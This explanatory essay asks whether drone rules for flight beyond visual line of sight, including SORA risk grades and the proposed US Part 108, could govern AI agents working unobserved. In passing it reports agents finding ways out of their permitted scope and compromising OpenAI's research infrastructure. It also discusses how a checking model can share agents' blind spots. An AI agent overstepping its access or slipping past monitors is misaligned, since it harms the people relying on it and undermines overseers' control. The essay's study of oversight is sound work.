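# What drone rules for flight beyond the pilot's sight can teach the oversight of unobserved AI agents

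## What it means to fly out of sight or act unobserved

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A person on the ground steers it by radio or gives it a route that its autopilot follows. Most countries let people fly small drones with little paperwork, mainly on the condition that the pilot keeps the aircraft in sight. Aviation authorities call this flying within visual line of sight (VLOS), which means that the pilot or an observer can see the drone with their own eyes throughout the flight. Deliveries, pipeline inspections and searches after a disaster often cover distances too long for this. They require flight beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which nobody responsible for the drone can see it directly, though they may still monitor it through instruments. Regulators permit such flights if the operator limits harm to people on the ground, has a way to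 detect and avoid other aircraft, keeps the drone within an approved area, and provides evidence of reliability.

AI agents raise a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task through many steps and acts on software, accounts or other people. Companies increasingly let agents act unobserved, which here means without a human following each step as it happens, whether or not logs or automatic monitors exist. How much unobserved action to allow is unsettled. Drone regulators have worked for more than a decade on when an operator may stop watching, and their answers include thresholds and formulas, so it is worth asking whether those answers could govern agents too. Nobody appears to have published a detailed study of the idea. The closest work may be *Beyond Line of Sight*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In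 it, Matt Pearl and Kuhu Badgi suggest that the coming US drone rule could be a model for other autonomous systems, but they do not apply it to software agents.

### What the pilot's eyes are for

US law specifies why a pilot must watch a drone. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has governed most non-recreational drones under 55 pounds (25 kg) since 2016. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the pilot's duties under the rule. The pilot must know the drone's location, altitude and direction of flight, watch the airspace for other traffic and hazards, and determine that the drone does not endanger anyone's life or property. The rule also requires the pilot to know the drone's attitude, meaning how it is tilted. It allows no aid to vision except corrective lenses, so the pilot cannot use binoculars or a video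 feed to meet the requirement.

By watching the drone, the pilot locates it, notices other aircraft, notices people below, and recognises faults. The rule never names the last of these four jobs, so it is easy to overlook. A pilot who sees the drone wobble, sink or drift against the controls knows that something has failed, often without knowing what. One short rule can cover all four jobs because the pilot does them all by looking. Once the drone is out of sight, the operator has to find a separate replacement for each.

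Eyesight is not an especially good way to detect other aircraft, and regulators are willing to see it replaced. An avionics manufacturer, which has a commercial interest in the claim, told GAO that cameras can detect hard-to-see aircraft better than a human observer can. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the US rules. Its strategy report *Drone Normalization* (2026) urges aviation to "move on from looking out of plexiglass windows" and to rely on aircraft that share their positions electronically. On this view, an operator loses nothing by flying a drone out of sight if other means achieve what sight did.

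### Categories, waivers and Part 108

The European Union sorts drone flights by risk into three categories. Flights in the open category need no advance permission, but the drone must weigh less than 25 kg, fly no higher than 120 metres, stay within the pilot's sight and keep away from crowds. The specific category covers flights that exceed those limits, including most flights beyond the pilot's sight. The operator must assess the risks, usually with SORA, a ten-step method that determines how much the operator has to prove, and obtain an authorisation from the national aviation authority. For a few standard scenarios, a declaration is enough. The certified category covers flights about as dangerous as those of crewed aircraft, such as carrying passengers. Authorities require a certified aircraft, a licensed pilot and an approved operator, much as they do for an airline.

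American law has no direct equivalent of the specific category. An operator who wants to fly a small drone BVLOS usually applies for a waiver of the line-of-sight rule, which the FAA grants if it finds that the proposed operation can be safe on stated terms. The application must explain how the operator will detect and avoid other aircraft. GAO found that the FAA had approved more than 1,000 BVLOS waivers by December 2025 and that most of them relied on ADS-B In, a receiver that picks up the positions many crewed aircraft broadcast.

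Individual approvals can be as narrow as one company flying one type of drone between two named places. In November 2026, for example, the FAA cleared Skyways to fly its V2 drone from a Shell facility in Louisiana to a Shell platform in the Gulf (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Clears Skyways Drone for BVLOS Flight to Shell Gulf Platform*). This approach lets the regulator examine each operation closely, but it scales badly. The FAA expects 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029 and has already begun using AI to process waiver applications faster. Approving an AI agent's commands one at a time presents the same difficulty.

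Part 108 is the FAA's attempt to replace case-by-case permission with a standing rule for routine BVLOS flight. An advisory committee the agency convened in June 2021 produced 70 recommendations, and Congress then ordered a rule in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024, and published its proposal on 7 August 2025. In January 2026 it reopened comments on two disputed matters, which aircraft must give way and how aircraft make themselves electronically visible. A draft of the final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026); the statutory deadline is 7 December. Part 108 is therefore still a proposal, but its general direction is clear. As CSIS describes it, an operator would show once that its systems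 meet defined standards and could then fly in many places without asking again, and responsibility would move from the individual pilot to the operating organisation.

### Seen, followed by instruments, or not followed

"Unobserved" can describe a drone that has flown behind a hill while a technician tracks it on a screen, or a drone that nobody is tracking. Because the word is this loose, this section needs to separate three conditions.

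A drone is seen directly when a person watches the aircraft itself. It is followed by instruments when nobody sees it but information about it reaches a person or an automatic system in time to change what happens next. It is not followed when no such information arrives, or when it arrives too late to matter. Even a perfect recording doesn't count as following the drone if someone opens it only after the crash, though it is useful for the next flight.

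Operators normally follow a BVLOS drone through instruments. One commercial operator that GAO met runs an operations centre where staff watch nearby aircraft through ADS-B In and can direct the company's drones away from them. Crewed aircraft with the right equipment broadcast their position at least once a second, whereas radar updates every 5 to 12 seconds. The staff may therefore know more than a pilot watching the sky, but only about aircraft that broadcast, and gliders, balloons and some crop dusters are not required to. Safety therefore depends partly on the quality of the data, and the FAA has proposed a companion rule, Part 146, to oversee the companies that supply it.

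A drone that has lost its radio link may keep flying with nobody monitoring it, following a procedure its operator programmed beforehand. Regulators treat this as a failure that the operator must plan for, not as an ordinary way to fly. BVLOS rules are therefore a precedent for giving up direct sight while keeping instruments, but they offer very little precedent for giving up both.

The scale needs some adjustment for software, because people observe an agent only through a screen, never directly as a pilot sees a drone. The closest equivalent to direct sight is a person who reads each step as it happens and can stop the next one. Some common arrangements are harder to place on the scale.

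Suppose a coding agent works from midnight to nine, when nobody can intervene, and an engineer reads its log in the morning. The log may be far more complete than any pilot's view of a drone, but whether the agent was followed depends on what the engineer can still change. If the agent edited a separate copy of the code, and no edit takes effect until the engineer accepts it, the agent can count as followed for those edits. If it also emailed customers during the night, it was not followed for the emails, because the engineer read the log too late to stop them. The classification therefore applies to each action, according to how long its effects stay reversible, rather than to the agent as a whole. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, describes a similar case in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

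Anthropic has published figures on its use of another model to check agents' actions. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report three things, including how well they oversee their agents. The figures appear in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A real-time monitor examines agents' actions before they take effect and can block or adjust dangerous ones. In August 2026 the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions and found that the monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them, roughly one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions in the month. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. About 50 of those, the highest-priority ones, go to a human.

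These agents count as followed under the timing test, because the real-time monitor can act before the harm. They still act unobserved in the sense defined earlier, because no human follows the steps; people see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. The lack of a human does not by itself break the parallel with drones, since some drones carry software that takes a sensor reading and steers away from another aircraft with no human decision in between. The problem is that the monitor differs from a drone's sensor in two ways. An ADS-B receiver is a different sort of device from the drone that carries it, while a checking model may resemble the agents it checks closely enough to share their blind spots. Engineers can also test the receiver's reading against an aircraft's true position, but the model's output is a judgement about whether an action is dangerous. A low blocking rate could therefore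 mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses dangerous actions. Telling which would require knowing how many dangerous actions got through.

### How much agents now do unaided

The best recent figures come from AI companies that have measured their own research staff. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) on 18 November, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) summarises its estimates. In October, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human intervention, up from 23% in March. Over the same months, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate.

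Agents' performance varies widely around the averages. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A single permission for all of an agent's work would give it too much freedom on the coding tasks and too little on the checks. Drone authorities avoid this problem by approving an operation, meaning a specific aircraft doing a specific job in a specific place.

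An agent that works unaided may still be observed, however. A researcher might watch an agent for three hours without intervening, or ignore it for the same three hours. Success rates measure how often agents need help, not whether anyone is watching. Running time is better evidence of that. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent eight hours watching one agent at a time could follow less than a fifth of it. The true share could be higher, because agents may spend part of that time waiting, with nothing to see. Still, more than two thirds of researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once, and it is hard to believe that they were reading every step.

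People still supervise AI agents, but they seem to check in only from time to time, and the agents do a great deal between checks. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), published in September, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. At Anthropic, Claude led about 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude did not run fully on its own in any of the work the company measured.

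### The argument under test

The case for carrying drone rules over to agents can be put as four premises.

1. Permission to fly a drone out of sight rests on substitutes for the pilot's sight.
2. Each substitute has a counterpart for AI agents.
3. People can measure or engineer those counterparts well enough.
4. Someone can check the counterparts and withdraw permission when they fail.

If all four hold, regulators or companies could give agents graduated autonomy, meaning permission to act unobserved that widens or narrows in defined steps according to risk and evidence. If only some of the substitutes have good counterparts, only part of the scheme carries over.

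The premise about substitutes mostly holds, but "substitute" has to include measures that reduce the need for sight as well as measures that replace it. Detecting other aircraft by radio plainly replaces looking out for them. Flying a light drone over empty fields only makes sight matter less, because there are few people to hit.

The main terms in drone rules have obvious counterparts for agents. People under the flight path correspond to people whom an agent's mistakes could hurt; other aircraft, to other users and agents working in the same systems; the approved area, to the files, accounts and networks the agent may touch; and a flight record, to a record of tasks. But the similarity may not go deeper, because a failing drone falls or drifts without looking for a way out of its approved area, while agents sometimes find one. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised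 its research infrastructure.

The argument may be weakest on measurement. A drone has a known mass and top speed, and an official can look up the population density of the ground below it. There is not yet a comparably solid measure of the harm an agent could do with access to a company's email. The success rates above measure usefulness, not safety. An agent that fails at 75% of a class of coding tasks may be safe if every failure is obvious, while an agent that succeeds at 99% may be unsafe if it deletes something in the remaining 1%.

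Even aviation manages checking and withdrawal only in part. CSIS notes that the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, against about a dozen in 2017, and a regulator cannot withdraw permission from operators who never requested it. At present, the company that grants an AI agent permission is usually also the one that withdraws it. After the July discovery, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs used, restored it with more restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Withdrawal is therefore possible, but work can shift to other models. When OpenAI further restricted one class of models in August, the computing power allotted to that class in the affected work fell by 59.2% in the following week, and increased use of other models made up about 85% of the drop. Anthropic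 plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their announced duties are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, but do not include the power to stop an agent.

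## How regulators turn risk into required proof

Before an aviation authority lets a drone fly out of sight, it has to decide how safe the flight must be and how much proof of safety to demand. SORA, the method that European operators usually follow when they apply, links the two decisions by requiring stronger evidence when a failure could do more harm. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published the current version, 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). Each country decides whether to adopt JARUS's guidelines. The European Union adopted SORA, with a few changes, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by its aviation safety agency, EASA.

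### Targets for deaths and collisions

The method starts from a target level of safety, the highest rate of deaths or collisions that the rules accept for people not involved in the operation. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours, or about 114 years of continuous flight. Where pilots avoid collisions by watching for other aircraft, as in most uncontrolled airspace, the target is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours. Where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, as in most controlled airspace, it is fewer than one per billion hours. JARUS chose these rates so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do, reasoning that society already accepts that much risk.

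An authority cannot check a new operation against such a rate directly, because no new operation has flown anywhere near a million hours. SORA therefore splits the rate into two parts:

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × average deaths per loss of control

Suppose that losing control of a drone over a certain town would kill an average of one person in every ten cases. To stay within one death per million flight hours, the operator may lose control at most once per 100,000 hours. Over emptier land, where the same failure kills one person in every thousand cases, the limit is once per 1,000 hours. The operator can meet the target by losing control less often or by making each loss less deadly. Most of SORA is a way of balancing these two factors without calculating either exactly.

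JARUS defines loss of control of the operation as a state that contingency procedures cannot handle, or whose outcome depends largely on luck. A drone that drifts out of its approved airspace and comes down in a field counts as a loss of control even if nobody is hurt, while one that loses its radio link and flies home by a procedure its operator planned does not. Losses of control happen far more often than deaths, so operators have more of them to learn from.

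The definition applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database, and the company recovers only because an engineer happened to have copied it that afternoon. By this definition, the company lost control of the agent, even if no customer noticed.

### Scoring the danger

In the first of SORA's ten steps, the operator describes the route, the aircraft, the crew and the procedures. Steps two and three score the danger to people on the ground, steps four to six deal with other aircraft, and step seven combines the scores into a grade.

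The operator looks up the ground risk class, a number from 1 to 10, in a table that sorts drones by size and top speed and places by population density. For example, a delivery drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 metres per second (108 km/h) might fly over a suburb with fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre. It belongs in the column for drones of up to 3 metres and 35 metres per second, where the class is 3 over remote land with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre and rises by one for each tenfold increase in density. The flight over the suburb is therefore class 6. A drone that weighs no more than 250 grams and flies no faster than 25 metres per second is class 1 almost anywhere, because it can do so little damage.

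Two rules stop operators from choosing inputs that understate the risk. Operators must enter the drone's highest possible speed, even for a slow flight. EASA points out that a speed limit may not hold once control is lost. They must also use the population density of the most crowded part of the area where the drone might come down, not the average. The suburban drone would score 7 instead of 6 if its top speed were 40 metres per second or if its route included one district of apartment towers.

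The same strictness would make sense for AI agents. A company that wants an agent to tidy its staff's calendars should score the agent's risk by everything its login can reach, including email accounts, because a narrow task offers no protection once the agent has gone wrong.

In step three, the operator may subtract points for measures that make a loss of control less deadly. Each point stands for roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Suppose the suburban operator subtracts one point because most people below are indoors, under roofs the drone could not break through, and another for a parachute. The final ground risk class is then 4. An operation that still scores above 7 is too dangerous for SORA, and the operator has to change the plan or consider the certified category.

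The air risk class is a letter from a (almost never) to d (often) for how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. A decision tree sorts airspace into 12 types by altitude, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban, and gives each type a letter. The operator can lower the letter by flying only at quiet times or within certain boundaries. The final letter determines how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft. In this example, the suburban drone ends up in class b, where encounters are unlikely but possible.

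Human observation still counts in this system, as one of several safeguards that each lower the risk rating by a fixed amount. An observer who scans the sky beside the pilot lowers the air risk class by one letter, though never to class a, the lowest. Observing the ground can lower the ground risk class by one point. By the same logic, a company whose staff read each of an agent's steps would get a better risk rating for that agent, but permission to run it would not depend on reading every step.

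Step seven turns the two scores into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL), a grade from I to VI that sets how much the operator must prove about staying in control. Each ground class and each air class has a minimum SAIL, and the operation gets the higher of the two.

| Minimum SAIL | Final ground risk class | Air risk class |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2 or lower | a |
| II | 3 | b |
| III | 4 | – |
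| IV | 5 | c |
| V | 6 | – |
| VI | 7 | d |

The shelter and the parachute lower the suburban drone's ground class from 6 to 4, which lowers its SAIL from V to III. Because the higher of the two minimums applies, a good score for one danger cannot make up for a bad score for the other. In class c airspace, the same two measures would lower the SAIL only to IV, and in class d airspace it would stay at VI however much the operator reduced the ground risk.

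### What the grade requires

Step eight sets how reliably the drone must stay inside its approved area. In step nine, the SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet each of 17 safety objectives. These include a trained crew, regular maintenance, a suitable radio link and a design that can cope with bad weather.

For each objective, SORA specifies low, medium or high robustness, or none. Robustness is the lower of a safeguard's ratings for integrity (how well it reduces risk) and assurance (how well the operator has proved that it does). An excellent parachute backed only by the operator's word has high integrity but low assurance, so its robustness is low.

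The three levels of assurance differ in what proof is required and who checks it. At the low level, the operator declares that it meets the requirement, and the authority may ask for the supporting evidence. At the medium level, the operator supplies that evidence, typically from tests or past operations. At the high level, a competent third party, which may be the authority itself, verifies the claim. EASA is slightly more lenient at the medium level. An operator that follows a method EASA has published may not have to submit its evidence with the application, though the authority can still request it.

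By this standard, many safeguards on AI agents would rate poorly. Anthropic runs a monitor over its agents' actions, but the public evidence that it stops dangerous ones consists of the company's own figures. The monitor's robustness would therefore be low, however high its integrity, until the company gave someone else the means to check.

For the suburban drone, the drop from SAIL V to SAIL III makes 16 of the 17 objectives easier to meet:

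| Required robustness at SAIL V | At SAIL III | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Sound operating procedures that the crew follows |
| High | Medium | Competent operator; maintenance; check of the drone's configuration; crew training; crew coordination; crew fitness; outside services; defined weather limits; design for adverse conditions |
| High | Low | Competent manufacturer; safe and reliable system design; radio link; automatic protection against pilot error |
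| Medium | Low | Safe recovery from human error; usable controls |
| Medium | None | Essential components built to an airworthiness standard |

Under JARUS's scheme, 14 objectives require high robustness at SAIL V, compared with only one at SAIL III. A single mitigation point would bring the drone to SAIL IV, where four objectives require it. EASA is stricter about essential components and requires high robustness for them at SAIL V.

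The biggest reductions are mostly in requirements for the aircraft's design and manufacture, while the requirement for procedures does not ease at all. At moderate risk, an authority wants verified procedures from the operator but largely trusts the manufacturer's engineering. The same priorities would suit AI agents, because a company can already write, rehearse and open to inspection its procedures for supervising an agent, whereas methods for verifying how a model will behave are much less mature.

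In the EU, the SAIL also determines who must approve the drone's design. At SAIL V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate from EASA, the kind of approval an airliner's design receives. At SAIL IV, it needs a narrower design verification report, also from EASA. At SAIL III and below, the national authority may accept a statement from the designer. A parachute and a suburb full of solid roofs could therefore lower the SAIL enough that the manufacturer doesn't need a type certificate. Because a parachute can make this much difference, EASA expects a verification report for any device used to claim the highest credit for softening an impact, whatever the SAIL.

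In the tenth step, the operator compiles the comprehensive safety portfolio, a set of documents that connects every claim from the earlier steps to its evidence. If the evidence falls short, the operator can gather more, add safeguards, change the drone or plan a less risky flight. JARUS advises operators to agree with the authority on the scores and the resulting requirements before they assemble the evidence, so that they do not spend money proving the wrong thing. Approval then covers a series of flights. It can include sites not yet chosen if the operator shows that it can assess them correctly by itself.

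### Fixed categories in the proposed US rule

Part 108 would leave operators less to argue about. FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes five categories of flight over people, defined by population density, with restrictions and required safeguards increasing from each category to the next. Flights over large open-air gatherings, such as concerts, would be banned in all five. A law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), describes Category 1 as remote or unpopulated land and Category 5 as major downtowns. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) adds that the agency would treat a single dataset, LandScan USA, as the authority on how many people live where.

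An operator would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits are for lower-risk work, and the FAA could issue them quickly because they limit the weight of the drones, the size of the fleet and the type of operation. DLA Piper gives the weight limits as 55 pounds (25 kg) for parcel delivery and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg) for agriculture. Certificates are for heavier or faster drones and larger fleets. The FAA would review these operations thoroughly before approving them, and would require a training programme and a safety management system, which is a formal process for finding and correcting hazards. According to *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a summary by another law firm, Pillsbury, permit holders could fly only in Categories 1 to 3. Categories 4 and 5 would require a certificate.

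Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the FAA accepts and declare that the drones comply, instead of obtaining traditional airworthiness certificates. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, describes this arrangement in its analysis *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. In SORA's terms, this is closer to a declaration than to third-party verification, although manufacturers would have to keep their test data.

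Under SORA, a parachute can move an operation to an easier grade, whereas under the proposed Part 108, as the FAA summarises it, the category depends on where the drone flies and determines which safeguards are required. The FAA (2025) calls the proposed rules performance-based, which generally means that they specify a result and let the operator choose how to achieve it. Operators would have that freedom only within a category. Fixed categories are quicker to apply and make it harder for operators to get easier requirements through clever paperwork, but they are less fair to an operator whose safeguards are unusually good.

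For AI, the more important difference may be that Part 108 considers fleet size. SORA's target is a rate per flight hour, so it does not limit total deaths. A company that flew 10 million hours a year could kill nine people in that time and still meet the ground target. Part 108 would send a large fleet through the more thorough review even if each of its drones were no more dangerous than a small operator's.

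Companies can add agents far more easily than drones. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026. If one in a million had caused serious harm, there would have been over a thousand cases that month. Copies of one model may also fail in the same way at the same time. JARUS recommends checking for this problem in drone light shows, where one fault could affect many aircraft at once. A permission scheme for agents should probably limit the number of copies as well as grade each one.

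### What would count as harm from an agent

SORA covers only one kind of harm, the death of third parties on the ground or in other aircraft. JARUS leaves out privacy, environmental and financial harm, and slow harms such as toxic emissions. It also leaves out damage to critical infrastructure, because this is hard to quantify and countries differ in how much it concerns them. JARUS recommends assessing that damage separately with the infrastructure's operator. EASA notes that national authorities may consider other harms, including cybersecurity, privacy and financial loss, but SORA has no scores for them.

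This is the first serious obstacle to using SORA for AI agents, because the harms SORA omits are the ones an office agent is most likely to cause. An agent with access to a hospital's systems could leak a patient's records, pay a fraudulent invoice or take the booking system offline, and none of this would affect a SORA score unless somebody died.

Counting deaths is practical for JARUS because the definition is clear, authorities nearly always learn of a death, and dividing deaths by flight hours is simple. The obvious units for measuring harm from agents each fail in some way. Money is easy to add up, but companies have little reason to publicise their losses, and a leaked diagnosis is hard to price. Counting the people whose data an agent exposed would treat a diagnosis and an email address as equally serious. Repair time works for deleted files and mistaken payments, but not for irreparable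 harm.

Losses from agents also vary more in size than losses from drones. A small drone that falls on a street will rarely kill more than one or two people. An agent might make a thousand mistakes that cost $50 each and one that costs $50 million, and a simple count of incidents would give them all equal weight.

Perhaps regulators do not need a single unit of harm. SORA uses two, deaths for its ground target and collisions for its air target, and combines them only after converting each danger into a grade. An AI scheme could likewise keep separate scales for privacy, money and interrupted services, and grade each agent by its worst score. It would still need a way to judge whether a grade III danger to privacy is about as serious as a grade III danger to money.

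Part 108 suggests how regulators could start collecting the data. Operators would have to tell the FAA about any operation that causes more than $500 in property damage. These reports would create a record of a harm other than death, though the threshold would not determine who may fly. Regulators could set reporting thresholds for agents too, long before anyone agrees on how to compare harms such as leaked files and lost money.

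SORA's distinction between involved people and third parties is easier to reuse. EASA counts people as involved only if they have explicitly agreed to take part and accepted the risk. The engineer who starts an agent would normally meet that test, but customers who receive its emails and colleagues whose files happen to be in the folder it uses would not.

### Hours, actions and gaming the count

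A rate needs a measure of exposure as well as a unit of harm. Flight hours work for drones because a drone in the air can always fall on someone. Running hours are a poor measure for agents because an agent might read documents for six hours without affecting anyone and then send 400 emails in a minute. Faster chips would also let an agent take more actions per hour without making any of them safer.

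JARUS mentions that people sometimes measure deaths per take-off instead of per hour. A similar measure would fit agents better, and the natural unit is an action that the company cannot fully reverse, such as a payment, a sent message or a change to a live website.

Companies could manipulate such a count. An agent that sent thousands of harmless status updates would seem safer per message than one that sent only contracts. JARUS warns drone authorities about a similar trick, in which applicants claim land they never intend to use, just to change the population figures for the area next to it. A regulator of agents would have to compare them on the same kind of action, such as payments or contracts.

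### Whether grades mean anything without a target

Someone would also have to choose the acceptable rate. JARUS could borrow its targets from crewed aviation, where the risk to bystanders was already known. For an agent, the closest comparison is the person who would otherwise do the work. An agent that pays invoices, for example, should cause outsiders no more loss per thousand payments than a human clerk does. Some companies may have good enough records to set that target for payments, but probably no one has them for negotiating contracts or administering a computer network.

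A sceptic could say that, without a target, grades for agents would be meaningless. A drone's SAIL corresponds to a rate of losing control that, given the number of people below, should keep deaths under one per million flight hours. An agent's "grade III" would show only that someone had ranked it between grades II and IV.

But a ranking can be useful without numbers. Most people would agree that an agent that edits a copy of the code needs less proof than one that changes a live website, and that one that can move money out of the company needs more than either. That ranking is enough to require a declaration for the first agent, test results for the second and outside verification for the third. Even SORA is only partly numerical. JARUS states that the SAIL "is not quantitative" and instead corresponds to how robustly the operator must meet the objectives, and with what evidence. The 17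 objectives come from experts' experience of what has kept drones safe, and the table does not show how much each one reduces the accident rate.

This reply works for rules that only compare ratings. Robustness is the lower of two ratings and the SAIL is the higher of two grades, so both need only an agreed order and could work for agents today. Subtracting points for mitigations needs more than an order. The suburban drone can move from class 6 to class 4 because each point stands for roughly a tenfold difference in how deadly a loss of control would be, and the parachute and the roofs together make it about a hundred times less deadly. If the classes were only ranked, nobody could tell whether a parachute was worth one step, three or none. An AI company that subtracted one point for a monitor and another for restricted network access would have no such factor to justify the subtraction.

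Companies could measure some of these factors, though. Suppose a company hid 1,000 dangerous actions among an agent's ordinary ones and the monitor stopped 900. The monitor would have reduced that danger by a factor of ten, at least for actions like the ones in the test, and it could earn a point without anyone setting a target. A second monitor that missed the same 100 actions would earn no points because it would not reduce the danger any further.

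Measurements like this can support the steps between grades, but they cannot show that the whole scale is too lenient. If drones at SAIL III killed one person every 100,000 hours, regulators would know that the grade's requirements were too weak, because the rate would be ten times the target. If agents at grade III leaked private data once a week, a company could compare that rate with those at other grades, but it could not call the requirements too weak until someone decided what rate of leaks was acceptable.

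## Ground risk: limiting harm after control is lost

JARUS uses the term ground risk mitigation for anything that lowers a drone's ground risk class by making a loss of control less deadly. A parachute qualifies because it may save the person underneath if the motors fail. Maintenance, crew training and a better radio link make failures rarer, so they count towards the safety objectives instead.

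Whether a measure prevents failures or limits their harm depends on its effect, not on when someone takes it. An operator who moves a route away from a school before take-off leaves the drone just as likely to fail, but makes a failure less likely to kill someone.

### The formula

JARUS explains the mathematics of the ground risk classes in Annex F of SORA. The model breaks down the average number of deaths per loss of control into three terms:

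deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × people per square metre × area struck (m²) × chance that a person struck dies

The area struck, or critical area, is much larger than the drone. Draft guidelines from EASA (2023) define it as all the ground where a falling drone would be expected to hit a standing person during or after the loss of control. This includes the strip the drone crosses as it glides down and slides to a stop. *Multi-Aircraft Scheduling Optimization in Urban Environments* (2024) uses a similar formula but counts only a circle as wide as the aircraft is long. For a 3-metre drone, that circle is about 7 square metres, compared with 65 square metres under SORA.

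A drone's size matters more than its weight in this model. EASA's training presentation *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023) explains that an impact that transfers more than roughly 80 joules can kill, and that above this threshold size is the most important parameter.

Suppose a 3-metre drone flies over a suburb with 1,500 people per square kilometre, or 0.0015 per square metre. A crash that affects 65 square metres would strike about 0.1 people on average. JARUS assumes that most impacts are lethal, so we can take the chance of death as 1. If every loss of control ends in a crash, each one kills about 0.1 people on average, so the limit is one loss of control per 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example of a town.

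That is the rate SAIL V represents. Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a technical document in the Estonian transport authority's register, gives the assumed rate of losing control as 10 to the power of minus the SAIL per flight hour, or less than one loss per 100 hours at SAIL II, per 1,000 at SAIL III and per 100,000 at SAIL V. Solid roofs and a parachute together reduce the deaths a hundredfold, so the operator can lose control once per 1,000 hours and still meet the target. This is why the suburban drone's SAIL fell from V to III.

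But the classes are coarse. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, the top of the same population band, the unmitigated drone would kill about three people per million hours at the SAIL V rate. The assumption about lethality, by contrast, overstates the risk, at least for small drones. *Data-driven risk analysis of unmanned aircraft system operations* (2022), which modelled flights over Seoul, estimated the chance of death at 8–10% for a 1.1 kg drone falling from 20 metres.

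### Four mitigations in tenfold steps

EASA lists four kinds of mitigation, each with a fixed range of credit:

| Mitigation | What it reduces | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sheltering | People in the open | 1 or 2 |
| Restrictions on place and time | People near the route | 1 or 2 |
| Ground observation | People the drone passes over | 1 |
| Softer impact | Area struck, or chance of death | 1 or 2 |

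One point usually stands for a tenfold reduction in risk because JARUS built the ground risk table largely in tenfold steps. Most rows differ tenfold in population density, so a measure that removes 90% of the people at risk moves the flight down one row and lowers its class by one. Across the columns, each drone size has ten times the critical area of the size before it. The class is in effect a logarithm of the risk, so a point represents about the same reduction whether the operator puts fewer people at risk or shrinks the critical area.

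Operators can claim a first point for sheltering if their drone cannot break through a roof. EASA cites research showing that people generally spend at most 10% of their time outdoors, so such a drone threatens only about a tenth of the residents. For drones under 25 kg, a declaration from the operator is enough, except for flights over outdoor crowds. Operators who fly only when even more people are indoors, such as at night, can claim a second point. They cannot then also claim points for restrictions on place and time, because the same sleeping residents would count twice.

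Restrictions on place and time include crossing a market square only after the stalls have closed. For one point, the operator needs evidence that the restriction removes about 90% of the people at risk, and for two points, 99%. With ground observation, the crew watches most of the area below, directly or by camera, and steers the drone away from people.

Designers can soften the impact with parachutes, airframes that break apart, or rotors that keep turning and slow the fall. Since the model starts from the assumption that most impacts kill, a designer who relies only on softening the impact has to reduce the chance of death to about 10% to earn one point. EASA equates this with a 30% chance of a serious injury on a scale developed for car crash tests. SORA counts only deaths, so a parachute can earn full credit even if the people the drone hits are left with broken legs.

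EASA also requires that no single failure can both cause the loss of control and make the parachute less effective, and that a parachute opening by mistake does not endanger anyone. For two points, the parachute must also open automatically.

Sheltering, restrictions and observation all reduce exposure, the number of people the drone could hit. In a controlled ground area, the only people present have agreed to take part, so exposure cannot be reduced further. Even combined, the three measures therefore cannot lower the ground risk class below the class for such an area, which is 1 for a 3-metre drone and 2 for an 8-metre one. The operator is fully responsible for keeping other people out of the area.

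### The same terms for an AI agent

Each of the three terms has a counterpart for agents.

| Term for a drone | Counterpart for an agent | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| People per square metre | People, files and accounts within reach | Narrower access |
| Area struck | How many of them the agent affects before someone stops it | Limits on spending and volume |
| Chance that a person struck dies | Share of the harm that nobody can undo | Delays, backups and reversible actions |

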